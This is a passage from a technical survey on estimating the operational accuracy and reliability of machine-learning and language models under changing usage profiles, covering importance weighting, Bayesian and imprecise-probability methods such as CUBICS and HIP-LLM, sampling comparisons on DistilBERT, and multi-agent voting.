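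Testers who know how the mix has changed can reuse their old labels. In importance weighting, each labelled input counts in proportion to how much more common it has become:

w(x) = Q(x)/P(x).

For a random sample from the old profile, the estimated accuracy under the new one is

θ̂_Q = Σ w(x_i)H(x_i) / Σ w(x_i).

Suppose 100 labeled inputs consist of 90 high-confidence inputs with one error and ten low-confidence inputs with four. Each high-confidence input gets a weight of 0.7/0.9, or 0.78, and each low-confidence input gets a weight of 0.3/0.1, or 3. These weights lower the accuracy estimate from 95 to 87.2 percent, close to the true accuracy of 87.3 percent.

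Unequal weights make the estimate less precise. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size,

n_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²,

which equals n if all weights are equal. Here it is 69, so the 100 old labels seem to be worth 69 new ones. That is too optimistic in this case, because the formula uses only the weights, and the largest weights fall on the inputs whose outcomes are hardest to predict. If testers fixed the numbers of labels at 90 and 10 in advance, the standard error is 4.7 points, the same as with 50 random labels from the new profile.

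Neyman allocation, which labels 65 high-confidence and 35 low-confidence inputs, would give a standard error of only 2.6 points under the new profile. Testers who expect difficult inputs to become more common therefore have a reason to label more of them from the start.

Importance weighting fails where the old data have no coverage. Suppose 5 percent of new images show fog, and the old dataset contains none. Testers have no labeled fog images to weight up, so the estimate describes only the other 95 percent of use. If estimated accuracy on that 95 percent is 90 percent, overall accuracy could be anywhere from 85.5 to 90.5 percent. The effective sample size does not reveal this gap, because it depends only on inputs in the sample. If testers know P and Q, they can check the average weight, which should be close to 1 and would be about 0.95 here.

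For images, testers usually have to estimate the weights. One way is to train a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones, then weight each old input by the classifier's odds that it is new. But if a new scanner leaves a recognisable noise pattern on every scan, the classifier can separate old from new perfectly, and every old scan gets a weight of almost zero. Weighting by a few broad groups avoids this, but assumes that accuracy within each group has not changed. Reweighting cannot help if the correct answers have changed, because the old labels are then wrong.

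### Carrying uncertainty about the profile into the estimate

Testers may know that the profile could change, but not how. For conventional software, *Sensitivity of Software System Reliability to Usage Profile Changes* (Weyns and Runeson, 2007) calculates how sensitive a system's reliability is to many independent changes in use. In the example with two groups, each additional percentage point of low-confidence inputs lowers accuracy by 0.39 points.

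In *Reliability assessment of service-based software under operational profile uncertainty*, Pietrantuono, Popov and Russo (2020) include uncertainty about the operational profile in the reliability estimate itself. They study web services, which other programs call over the internet. Their method divides the input space into partitions and applies Bayesian inference in two stages. They tried it on invented examples and real web services, and discuss its use when the true profile differs from the one used in testing or keeps changing.

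Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, sets out a model of this kind for self-driving vehicles. The overall probability of an accident per mile is

Θ = Ψ₁Θ₁ + … + Ψ_kΘ_k,

where Ψ_i is the share of miles in operating condition i, such as rain on a motorway, and Θ_i is the probability of an accident per mile in that condition. Both are uncertain. The shares follow a Dirichlet distribution, which describes uncertain proportions that add up to 1. With parameters a₁, …, a_k and their sum A, each share has

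mean a_i/A and variance a_i(A − a_i) / (A²(A + 1)).

A is roughly the number of observations on which the belief about the shares rests.

The same model works for the two groups of inputs. Suppose testers expect 10 percent of future inputs to have low confidence, but are only as certain as 20 observed inputs would make them, so A is 20. The share of low-confidence inputs then has a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points, which adds 2.6 points of uncertainty to the accuracy. With 100 labels under Neyman allocation, the sampling error is 1.4 points. The total is about 2.9 points, and would still be 2.6 with unlimited labels.

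Choosing A is difficult. The operational dataset has 1,000 inputs, so A could be 1,000 if the testers were sure that future inputs will come from the same profile. A value of 20 expresses doubt about that, but the testers cannot tell from the old data how much doubt is reasonable. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) study language models in *More Agents, More Reliable?* and give each share an interval instead of choosing a single prior.

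Popov mainly argues that a model with one accident rate for all miles can be too optimistic, for example if most test miles were on quiet motorways. If the model has a separate rate for each driving condition, the predicted accident rate can even rise after a period without accidents. This could happen, for example, if much of the driving took place in difficult conditions, so the assessor concludes that these conditions are more common than expected.

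### CUBICS: estimates by situation

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, apply a similar model to a neural network that detects people and vehicles in street scenes. They divide driving into situations by weather and time of day, estimate performance in each, and weight the results by how often each situation occurs. If the car cannot identify the situation with certainty, they divide the observation among the possible situations. For example, a failure observed with 80 percent confidence in one situation and 20 percent in another counts as 0.8 failures in the first and 0.2 in the second.

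Within a situation with r successes and s failures, the estimate is

(r + 1)/(r + s + 2),

the mean of a Beta distribution after a uniform prior. Herd and colleagues also report an uncertainty of 2/(r + s + 2), which falls as observations accumulate. In a simulation with eight situations and 5,000 observations, the estimates converged towards the known success rates.

They then used the 10,000 validation images of BDD100K, a public collection of driving scenes, and measured recall, the share of people in the images that the network found:

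| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The network does badly in fog, which the pooled figure doesn't show. Herd and colleagues present fog at dawn or dusk as a case for more testing or restricted use because there are so few observations. But if the 22 people appeared in separate images, a 95 percent interval for recall is 8 to 45 percent, already well below the pooled 65 percent. The evidence is weaker if many of them were in the same few images.

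When Herd and colleagues combined the situations again, they got the same overall recall of 65.3 percent but about 21 times the variance, which widened the margin of error from about ±0.6 to ±2.8 points. They attribute the increase to situations with little data and to uncertainty about how often each situation occurs.

These two sources of variance should not widen the margin so much. If the same random sample supplies both the shares of the situations and the results within them, the two variances add up to the pooled variance, by the law of total variance. The extra width probably comes mostly from the rules of subjective logic, the calculus Herd and colleagues use to combine beliefs. A wider margin may still be sensible if the operational profile could change, but this calculation does not measure how much it could change.

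The separate estimates are the more useful result, because testers can reweight them for a new location. If a tenth of pedestrians there appeared in fog at dawn or dusk, and recall for the rest stayed at about 65 percent, overall recall would be about 61 percent. The method cannot account for situations that nobody has listed, and with many attributes, most situations will have hardly any data.

### When the records lack detail

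Testers can separate situations or kinds of failure only if the records of use distinguish them. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in a study of operational-data fidelity, examine a monitor that can stop a vehicle's planned manoeuvre. The monitor can fail by stopping a safe manoeuvre (a false positive) or by allowing an unsafe one (a false negative). They ask what happens if the log records that the monitor failed but not which kind of failure occurred.

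Salako and Muhammad extend conservative Bayesian inference, which assumes the least favourable prior, to two failure probabilities. In their example, the engineer is 90 percent confident that the total failure probability is at most about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, and believes that neither kind of failure can have a probability below 10⁻¹⁵. The monitor makes enough correct decisions to give 95 percent confidence in some upper limit on its failure probability, then fails once. They calculate how many more correct decisions it takes to restore that confidence.

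The missing detail makes no difference until a failure occurs. If one occurs after about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions, an engineer who doesn't know its type needs roughly 10¹⁰ more correct decisions, while one who does needs about 10¹³, a thousand times as many. Without the belief that each kind of failure has a minimum probability, no number of correct decisions would be enough.

An engineer who knows the failure was a false negative must consider that a good monitor might almost never produce one, which would make the failure strong evidence that this monitor is bad. When the log doesn't record failure types, the calculation leaves out this possibility. The engineer with less information therefore needs less evidence, and a calculation meant to be cautious is too optimistic. Salako and Muhammad recommend repeating the calculation for every combination of failure types that fits the log and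 using the lowest confidence.

These figures come from formulas and assumed beliefs, not records of real vehicles, and the size of the gap depends on extreme assumptions such as the minimum of 10⁻¹⁵. The practical advice applies more generally, so the hospital should record whether each error was a missed tumour or a false alarm, because it may be impossible to reconstruct this later.

The study also shows that a long run of correct decisions under stable conditions can mislead. When Salako and Muhammad allowed for some doubt that successive decisions are independent, confidence in the monitor first rose with the number of correct decisions but eventually fell towards zero. A monitor that fails too often overall can still succeed many times in a row while conditions remain easy.

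### Whether representative samples overestimate accuracy

In 2021, Guerriero and colleagues argued for looking for mispredictions with DeepEST instead of drawing a representative sample. One reason they gave is that if actual use drifts from the use that the sample represents, unexpected mispredictions can make the actual accuracy much lower than the estimate.

Their experiments do not test this. They drew all their samples from the same test sets they used to calculate the true accuracies, so there was no drift. As evidence, they report that random sampling and CES usually overestimated accuracy, but rare failures are enough to explain this for random sampling.

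DeepEST would not avoid the error either, because its estimate also equals, on average, the accuracy on the old dataset. In the example with two groups, both methods would give about 95.1 percent on average even though the accuracy in use had fallen to 87.3 percent.

A better argument for labelling suspicious inputs is that they may become more common. Testers can then reweight the old labels, and the new estimate will be more precise because more of those labels come from the growing group, as with Neyman allocation above. But if drift brings more high-confidence mistakes, for instance from a new scanner, DeepEST will have few labels for such inputs.

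### Monitoring and repeating the test

For changes in the mix of inputs, testers can work out in advance when to act. If the hospital requires an accuracy of 92 percent, it can solve

0.99 − 0.39 × share = 0.92,

which gives a low-confidence share of 17.9 percent. Software can track this share every day at almost no cost, and the hospital should repeat the test before the share gets that high.

*Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications* (2025) describes two more elaborate detectors, which compare new inputs with old ones in other ways and need no labels after deployment. It also describes a score that indicates when a model has deteriorated enough to need retraining. Such detectors help the hospital decide when to look more closely, but the hospital also needs to label some random scans at regular intervals, in case the correct answers change.

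The number of labels the hospital needs depends on the size of the drop it wants to detect. With a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, about 100 random labels give a 90 percent chance of detecting a fall from 95.1 to 87.3 percent. Detecting a fall of only two points takes about 1,160 labels. With twelve such tests a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46 percent, so the hospital should confirm an alarm with a second sample before it withdraws the network.

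If testers add new results to old ones, the combined estimate can hide a recent drop in accuracy. Suppose a network was right on 950 of 1,000 inputs last year and on 80 of 100 this month. The combined figure is 93.6 percent, although the current accuracy is probably around 80 percent. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that CUBICS has this weakness, since it never discounts old observations.

A new test is needed after events such as retraining the network, replacing a scanner or admitting a new group of patients, whatever the monitoring shows. Salako and Muhammad likewise limit their results to the periods between major software updates or changes of environment. *A Hybrid Framework for Web Services Reliability and Performance Assessment* (Guerriero, Mirandola and colleagues, 2019) combines monitoring with tests of the running service, so that changes in the service or its use trigger new tests.

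A new test can sometimes build on earlier ones. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) describes a process, based on an industry standard for software reliability, that updates its models when the environment changes, looks for the groups of inputs most sensitive to the change, and adds tests there.

If only the mix has changed, the hospital can reweight its old labels and add new ones from the groups that have grown. If a new scanner supplies a fifth of all scans, the hospital can treat those scans as a new stratum. If the network is correct on 45 of 50 labelled scans from that machine and has 95.1 percent accuracy on the rest, the overall estimate is 0.8 × 0.951 + 0.2 × 0.90, or 94.1 percent. If the definition of malignancy has changed, doctors must review the old diagnoses under the new definition before the hospital can reuse them as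 labels.

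## Operational testing of language models

The hospital's network takes one scan and gives one of two answers. Language models such as those behind ChatGPT take almost any text and reply in free text, generated one word or word fragment at a time. Operational accuracy can still mean the probability of a correct output on an input from the operational profile, but testers first have to decide what an input is, which uses the profile covers and what counts as correct.

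### What counts as an input and a correct output

A customer who disputes a bill may need several messages to settle it. Testers can count correct replies or settled disputes, which can give very different results. If every dispute takes five replies, and each reply has an independent 95 percent chance of being correct, only 77 percent of disputes (0.95^5) are handled without an error. Zhao therefore wants testers to define where a task begins and ends, and how to count a conversation that the customer abandons or the model passes to a person.

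The profile also depends on whether it counts conversations or turns. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) reports an average of 1.35 turns for conversations about translation and 1.08 for requests to create an image, with longer conversations where users have to clarify or refine what they want. Topics with these longer conversations make up a larger share of turns than of conversations.

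A general-purpose model also has many uses, and its operators publish only summaries of them. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to share their complete ChatGPT histories, which contained 202,590 conversations. Personal use made up 55 to 64 percent of conversations in every country. Health was a distinct topic in India and Brazil, translation between Urdu and English in Pakistan, and current affairs in Nigeria. Over three years, conversations in which users expressed themselves, rather than seeking information or delegating a task, rose from a few percent to roughly a fifth or more. The participants did paid work online and volunteered their data, so these shares don't describe whole countries, but they suggest that an operational profile depends on place and date.

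Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same input can produce a correct answer in one run and a wrong one in the next. If h(x) is the probability of a correct answer to input x, operational accuracy becomes θ = E[h(X)]. With n random inputs and r runs on each, the variance of the estimate is

Var(θ̂) = (1/n) × [Var(h(X)) + E[h(X)(1 − h(X))]/r].

Suppose the model always gets 80 percent of inputs right and gets the other 20 percent right half of the time. Its accuracy is 90 percent, and the two terms in the brackets are 0.04 and 0.05/r. Judging one answer to each of 200 inputs gives a standard error of 2.1 percentage points, while judging ten answers to each of 20 inputs takes just as many judgements but gives a standard error of 4.7 points. Judging ten answers to each of 200 inputs would reduce it to 1.5 points, but would take 2,000 judgements. Repeated runs are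 therefore worthwhile mainly when a computer can check the answers easily, for example by running generated code.

People also phrase the same request in different ways. In an experiment in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026), new wording substantially changed how a model classified borrowers by risk, although the information and the rules stayed the same. Zhao cites a study in which the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B differed by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. To include such variation, let P(d) be the frequency of request d and K(x | d) the share of users who phrase it as x. Then

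θ = Σ P(d) × K(x | d) × h(x),

where the sum covers all requests and phrasings. Testers who draw real messages at random capture both frequencies automatically. Those who write one standard prompt per task measure accuracy for a phrasing that users may hardly ever choose.

A summary or an email can be partly right. Testers can score each answer from 0 to 1 and estimate the average with the same sampling methods, using the score in place of H. But an average of 0.9 can mean that every answer has a small flaw or that one in ten is worthless. Zhao recommends reporting how severe failures are, for instance by estimating the probability of a serious one. Testers also need a rule for scoring refusals. In research that Zhao cites, models adapted to follow instructions were right more often, but they declined fewer questions and gave more plausible wrong answers. Whether such a model is more reliable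 depends partly on how testers count a refusal. Even with clear rules, people can disagree about an answer, and automatic judges make mistakes.

### DeepSample on a text classifier

Before the replication on program code, Asgari, Guerriero and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Operational Testing for Large Language Models Evaluation*, adapted DeepSample to DistilBERT, a compact version of the language model BERT, which they used to classify texts as positive or negative. The model was right on 92.3 percent of 1,821 items from the benchmark SST-2, 89.0 percent of 50,000 film reviews from IMDb, and 89.9 percent of a selection of 3,000 IMDb reviews. They compared seven sampling methods, with confidence or entropy as the auxiliary variable, at budgets of 50 to 800 labels and with 30 repetitions.

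Random sampling and gradient-based sampling were among the best methods for estimating accuracy, and stratified sampling was the worst. Asgari and colleagues show the errors only in plots, but in theory random sampling has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points with 200 labels on the full IMDb set. The number of mispredictions in 200 labels varied much more:

| Method | SST-2, confidence | SST-2, entropy | IMDb, confidence | IMDb, entropy |
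|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sampling | 16.7 | 16.1 | 21.9 | 23.0 |
| Gradient-based sampling | 18.2 | 15.4 | 22.9 | 22.0 |
| 2-UPS | 16.6 | 3.5 | 23.5 | 9.2 |
| RHC-S | 13.3 | 49.8 | 18.7 | 70.1 |
| DeepEST | 35.9 | 37.9 | 76.4 | 75.8 |
| Stratified sampling | 70.0 | 70.7 | 79.2 | 70.1 |
| SUPS | 85.3 | 70.2 | 78.8 | 71.5 |

When stratified sampling used confidence on SST-2, its count hardly varied between samples (standard deviation 0.8). It probably selected nearly all the uncertain texts for labelling each time, leaving few labels for the rest, which would explain its poor accuracy estimates.

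Confidence and entropy rank inputs identically when there are only two classes, so the large differences for RHC-S and 2-UPS probably come from how the experiment used the two measures. Because high entropy indicates doubt and high confidence indicates certainty, a method that samples in proportion to the raw value will oversample errors when it uses entropy and undersample them when it uses confidence. This would explain why RHC-S with confidence found fewer mispredictions than random sampling.

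SUPS samples with replacement, so its misprediction counts include duplicates, which are of little use to developers for retraining. With 800 labels on SST-2, it found an average of 350.5 mispredictions, but the dataset contains only about 141.

DistilBERT suits these methods because it is a classifier. Each review has one correct label, which remains valid when developers release a new version of the model, and the model's two probabilities provide a confidence value. When a model writes its answers, people have to judge each text, and a new version will produce new texts. The model's probabilities also apply to wordings rather than answers. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France and responds "Paris" 40 percent of the time, "It is Paris" 30 percent, "The capital is Paris" 25 percent and "Lyon" 5 percent. Its most likely wording has a probability of only 0.4, although the model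 is right 95 percent of the time.

The weighted estimators carry over to language models, since they need only known selection probabilities and a score for each selected answer. The difficulty is finding an auxiliary variable that predicts bad answers. Testers can still use random sampling or divide the inputs by kind of task. Asgari and colleagues leave question answering, summarization and other generative tasks to future work.

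### HIP-LLM

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) takes the second approach with its HIP-LLM method. It defines reliability as the probability that a model completes the next n tasks without failure. The tasks are independent draws from the operational profile, and each starts in a fresh chat. If the model's accuracy θ is known, its reliability is θ^n.

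HIP-LLM divides tasks into domains, such as coding and reasoning, and each domain into subdomains with their own failure probabilities. It treats subdomains of the same domain as related. Let μ be the typical accuracy in the domain and ν the number of test results that this expectation is worth. If the model gets C of N tasks in a subdomain right, its expected accuracy there is

(C + μν)/(N + ν).

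With μ = 0.8 and ν = 50, a model that gets 5 of 10 tasks right has an expected accuracy of 75 percent, because the estimate depends mostly on results from the rest of the domain. If it gets 500 of 1,000 right, its expected accuracy is 51 percent. HIP-LLM infers μ and ν from the results in all the subdomains of a domain rather than fixing them in advance.

This inference needs priors, and HIP-LLM accepts a range of priors instead of a single one. In the simple case of one subdomain with a Beta(a, b) prior, a and b might each lie anywhere between 1 and 3. After 7 correct answers out of 10, the expected accuracy is (7 + a)/(10 + a + b), which ranges from 57 to 71 percent. After 700 out of 1,000, it ranges only from 69.8 to 70.0 percent, so the choice of prior hardly matters.

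Testers have to set the ranges for the prior's parameters, a and b, carefully. In one example, an expert expects an accuracy of 80 to 90 percent, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues translate this into ranges of 8 to 18 for a and 2 to 4 for b. The prior mean is a/(a + b), so these ranges also allow a mean of 67 percent, when a = 8 and b = 4.

To combine the subdomains, HIP-LLM weights their accuracies by the operational profile, then does the same for the domains. The weights can matter a great deal. GPT-4o scored 90.9 percent on BoolQ, which asks yes/no questions about short passages, and 55.2 percent on RACE-H, a multiple-choice reading test at high-school level. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more consistent:

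| Model | BoolQ | RACE-H | 80% BoolQ, 20% RACE-H | 20% BoolQ, 80% RACE-H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.9% | 55.2% | 83.8% | 62.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.0% | 84.0% | 88.8% | 85.2% |

GPT-4o would have a 17 percent chance of completing ten tasks in a row without a failure with the first mix and a 0.9 percent chance with the second. Both mixes are illustrative, and nobody measured how often users ask either kind of question. In the main experiments, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues weighted the tasks by benchmark size, which gave coding 15 percent and reasoning 85 percent.

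The score of 55.2 percent may be a mistake. The smaller GPT-4o mini scored 82.0 percent on the same test, and the paper describes GPT-4o as ahead of the smaller model in the reliability curves for RACE-H. The calculation is correct either way, but the example is weak evidence that GPT-4o's performance was so uneven.

HIP-LLM is not clearly more accurate than simpler methods. In a simulation with small samples, a known accuracy of 58.6 percent and the correct profile, its estimates were off by 0.4 to 1.2 percentage points, depending on the prior, while a basic Bayesian model with uniform priors was off by 0.8 percentage points. The benefit of HIP-LLM is that testers can see how much the result depends on their assumptions.

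In *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs*, Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption that each task starts in a fresh chat. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 all the tasks in a domain in one long conversation, then fitted a hidden Markov model, in which the conversation moves between unobserved states with different success rates. For Claude's reasoning tasks, they used three states with success rates of 95, 66 and 16 percent, and the conversation tended to stay in the same state between tasks. This made the estimate of Claude's accuracy much less certain than HIP-LLM's estimate.

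The evidence that memory was responsible is weak. Shuffling the results removes any effect of order, but the 95 percent interval stayed about as wide (23 percentage points, compared with 22). In simulated data with independent outcomes, the hidden Markov model's interval was still almost six times as wide as HIP-LLM's. The extra parameters alone could therefore explain much of the added uncertainty.

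### Estimating the profile from a usage log

Users who keep a log of past tasks can estimate their own mix. If m_k of M logged tasks are of kind k, the obvious estimate is m_k/M, but this is zero for any kind of task that has not occurred yet. The imprecise Dirichlet model adds s imaginary tasks to the log without specifying their kind. The expected share of kind k then lies between

m_k/(M + s) and (m_k + s)/(M + s).

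At the lower limit none of the imaginary tasks are of kind k, and at the upper limit all of them are. Suppose a fifth of the logged tasks resemble RACE-H and the rest resemble BoolQ. With s = 2 and the scores above, GPT-4o's accuracy would be:

| Log | Share of tasks like RACE-H | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 tasks | 14.3 to 42.9% | 75.6 to 85.8% |
| 10 of 50 tasks | 19.2 to 23.1% | 82.7 to 84.0% |
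| 100 of 500 tasks | 19.9 to 20.3% | 83.6 to 83.8% |

A kind of task absent from a log of 50 could still have an expected share of up to 2/52, or 3.8 percent.

These ranges cover only the choice of prior. They don't account for future changes in use or for chance variation in which tasks were logged. With 10 of 50 tasks, a 95 percent Wilson interval for the true share runs from 11 to 33 percent, so the accuracy could be anywhere from about 79 to 87 percent.

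### Reliability of several models together

Tunctürk and colleagues use the imprecise Dirichlet model in a method for systems in which several language models, or agents, work on a task. But in their case study, they assumed a profile instead of estimating one from a log.

The system in the study lists the official hazard statements for a chemical from its page on the European Chemicals Agency's website. Three models process the same page, and a majority vote decides which statements to include. Each model processed nine substances ten times. No model failed on the substances with only one hazard statement. The assumed profile consisted of 20 percent such substances and 80 percent substances with several statements.

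| Configuration | Failures on substances with several statements | Overall failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 70 | 0.05 to 3.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 of 69 | 8.2 to 12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 70 | 33.9 to 37.7% |
| Majority vote, calculated from the three models | | 3.6 to 6.2% |
| Majority vote, estimated from the votes themselves | 1 of 70 | 1.2 to 5.0% |

Voting protected the system from its weakest model but was not clearly better than using GPT-5-mini alone. Adding agents therefore doesn't automatically make a system more reliable, and Tunctürk and colleagues advise comparing the system with the best single agent instead of the average one.

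The program that combines the answers can also fail. If it fails with probability θ_V, and at least two models fail with probability Φ, the system's failure probability is approximately

θ_V + (1 − θ_V)Φ.

GPT-5-mini made no mistakes in the test, so for substances with several statements Φ is roughly the probability that both other models fail. If they fail independently, this is 0.101 × 0.429, or 4.3 percent. With a voter that fails 5 percent of the time, the total failure probability rises to 9.1 percent, hardly better than the 10.1 percent for Gemini alone.

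If the models failed independently, there would be about three joint failures in 70 runs. None occurred, but this means little because all of Gemini's failures involved the same substance and Qwen's involved only three substances. The only wrong vote came when a call to Gemini failed for technical reasons and one of the two remaining models omitted a statement. When Tunctürk and colleagues counted each substance once, the ranges widened to 0.4 to 33.5 percent for GPT-5-mini and 4.8 to 40.7 percent for the calculated vote. Nine substances are too few to determine which is better.

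### Reliability for a particular user

In a paper from November 2026, Zhao argues that reliability is specific to a user. Two people with the same language model can have different failure rates because they ask for different things. They may also disagree about what counts as a failure, such as an email in the wrong tone. A coin toss, by contrast, involves no mix of tasks, so its probability of heads can be the same for everyone, and a tester can estimate it by counting.

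A single published score therefore applies only to users whose tasks match the mix behind it. If half of all users had the first mix of reading questions above and half had the second, GPT-4o's average accuracy would be about 73 percent, but no user would get that accuracy. The ranking of models can also change with the mix. Claude Haiku 3.5 scored 88.3 percent on BoolQ and 85.9 percent on RACE-H, so it is more accurate than GPT-4o for users with more than about 8 percent of their tasks like RACE-H, and slightly less accurate for other users.

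A score based on real use can still mainly reflect a minority of users, because the heaviest users dominate the profile if every conversation counts equally. In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's data, the median user had 60 conversations and the average was 162.

Zhao proposes replacing the general score with a claim about specific users, one version of the service and a defined failure. In a hypothetical example, a company will use a model for billing disputes only if it can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 2.5 percent of conversations end in a serious failure, such as wrong advice or a leak of account data. Tests give an estimate of 1.8 percent, but the upper limit is 2.9 percent, which is above the threshold, so the evidence is not yet good enough. The proposal is a research agenda, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

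### Publishing results by subdomain

Testers can avoid running a separate test for every user by publishing the accuracy in each subdomain and letting users apply their own weights, as in the GPT-4o example. HIP-LLM keeps the test results separate from the profile, so a user can update the weights without repeating the tests. This is better than publishing one number, and it would be enough if each subdomain had the same accuracy for every user.

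Subdomains can be too broad. *ShareChat* (2025), a dataset of conversations with five chatbots, sorts requests into seven topics, including writing, technical help and practical guidance. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella point out that in OpenAI's similar scheme, "practical guidance" covers both questions about symptoms and questions about religious practice. A user who asks only about symptoms can't work out the accuracy on those questions from the category's average. Differences in language and phrasing within a category cause the same problem.

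Testers need more labels in total if they divide the domain into narrower subdomains. OpenAI's full scheme has 24 topics. If accuracy is 90 percent, estimating it to within ±4.2 percentage points for every topic would take 4,800 labels in total, or 48,000 if testers also separated ten languages. Pooling information between similar subdomains, as HIP-LLM does, can reduce this number.

Weighting the results also can't make up for tasks that nobody tested, or for a user having stricter standards than the testers. Users who are unsure whether the tests cover their tasks or match their standards can draw a random sample of their own past tasks, run the current version of the model on them and judge the answers themselves. With 200 tasks and 90 percent accuracy, the margin of error is again ±4.2 points, but the estimate reflects the user's own mix of tasks, phrasing and standards.
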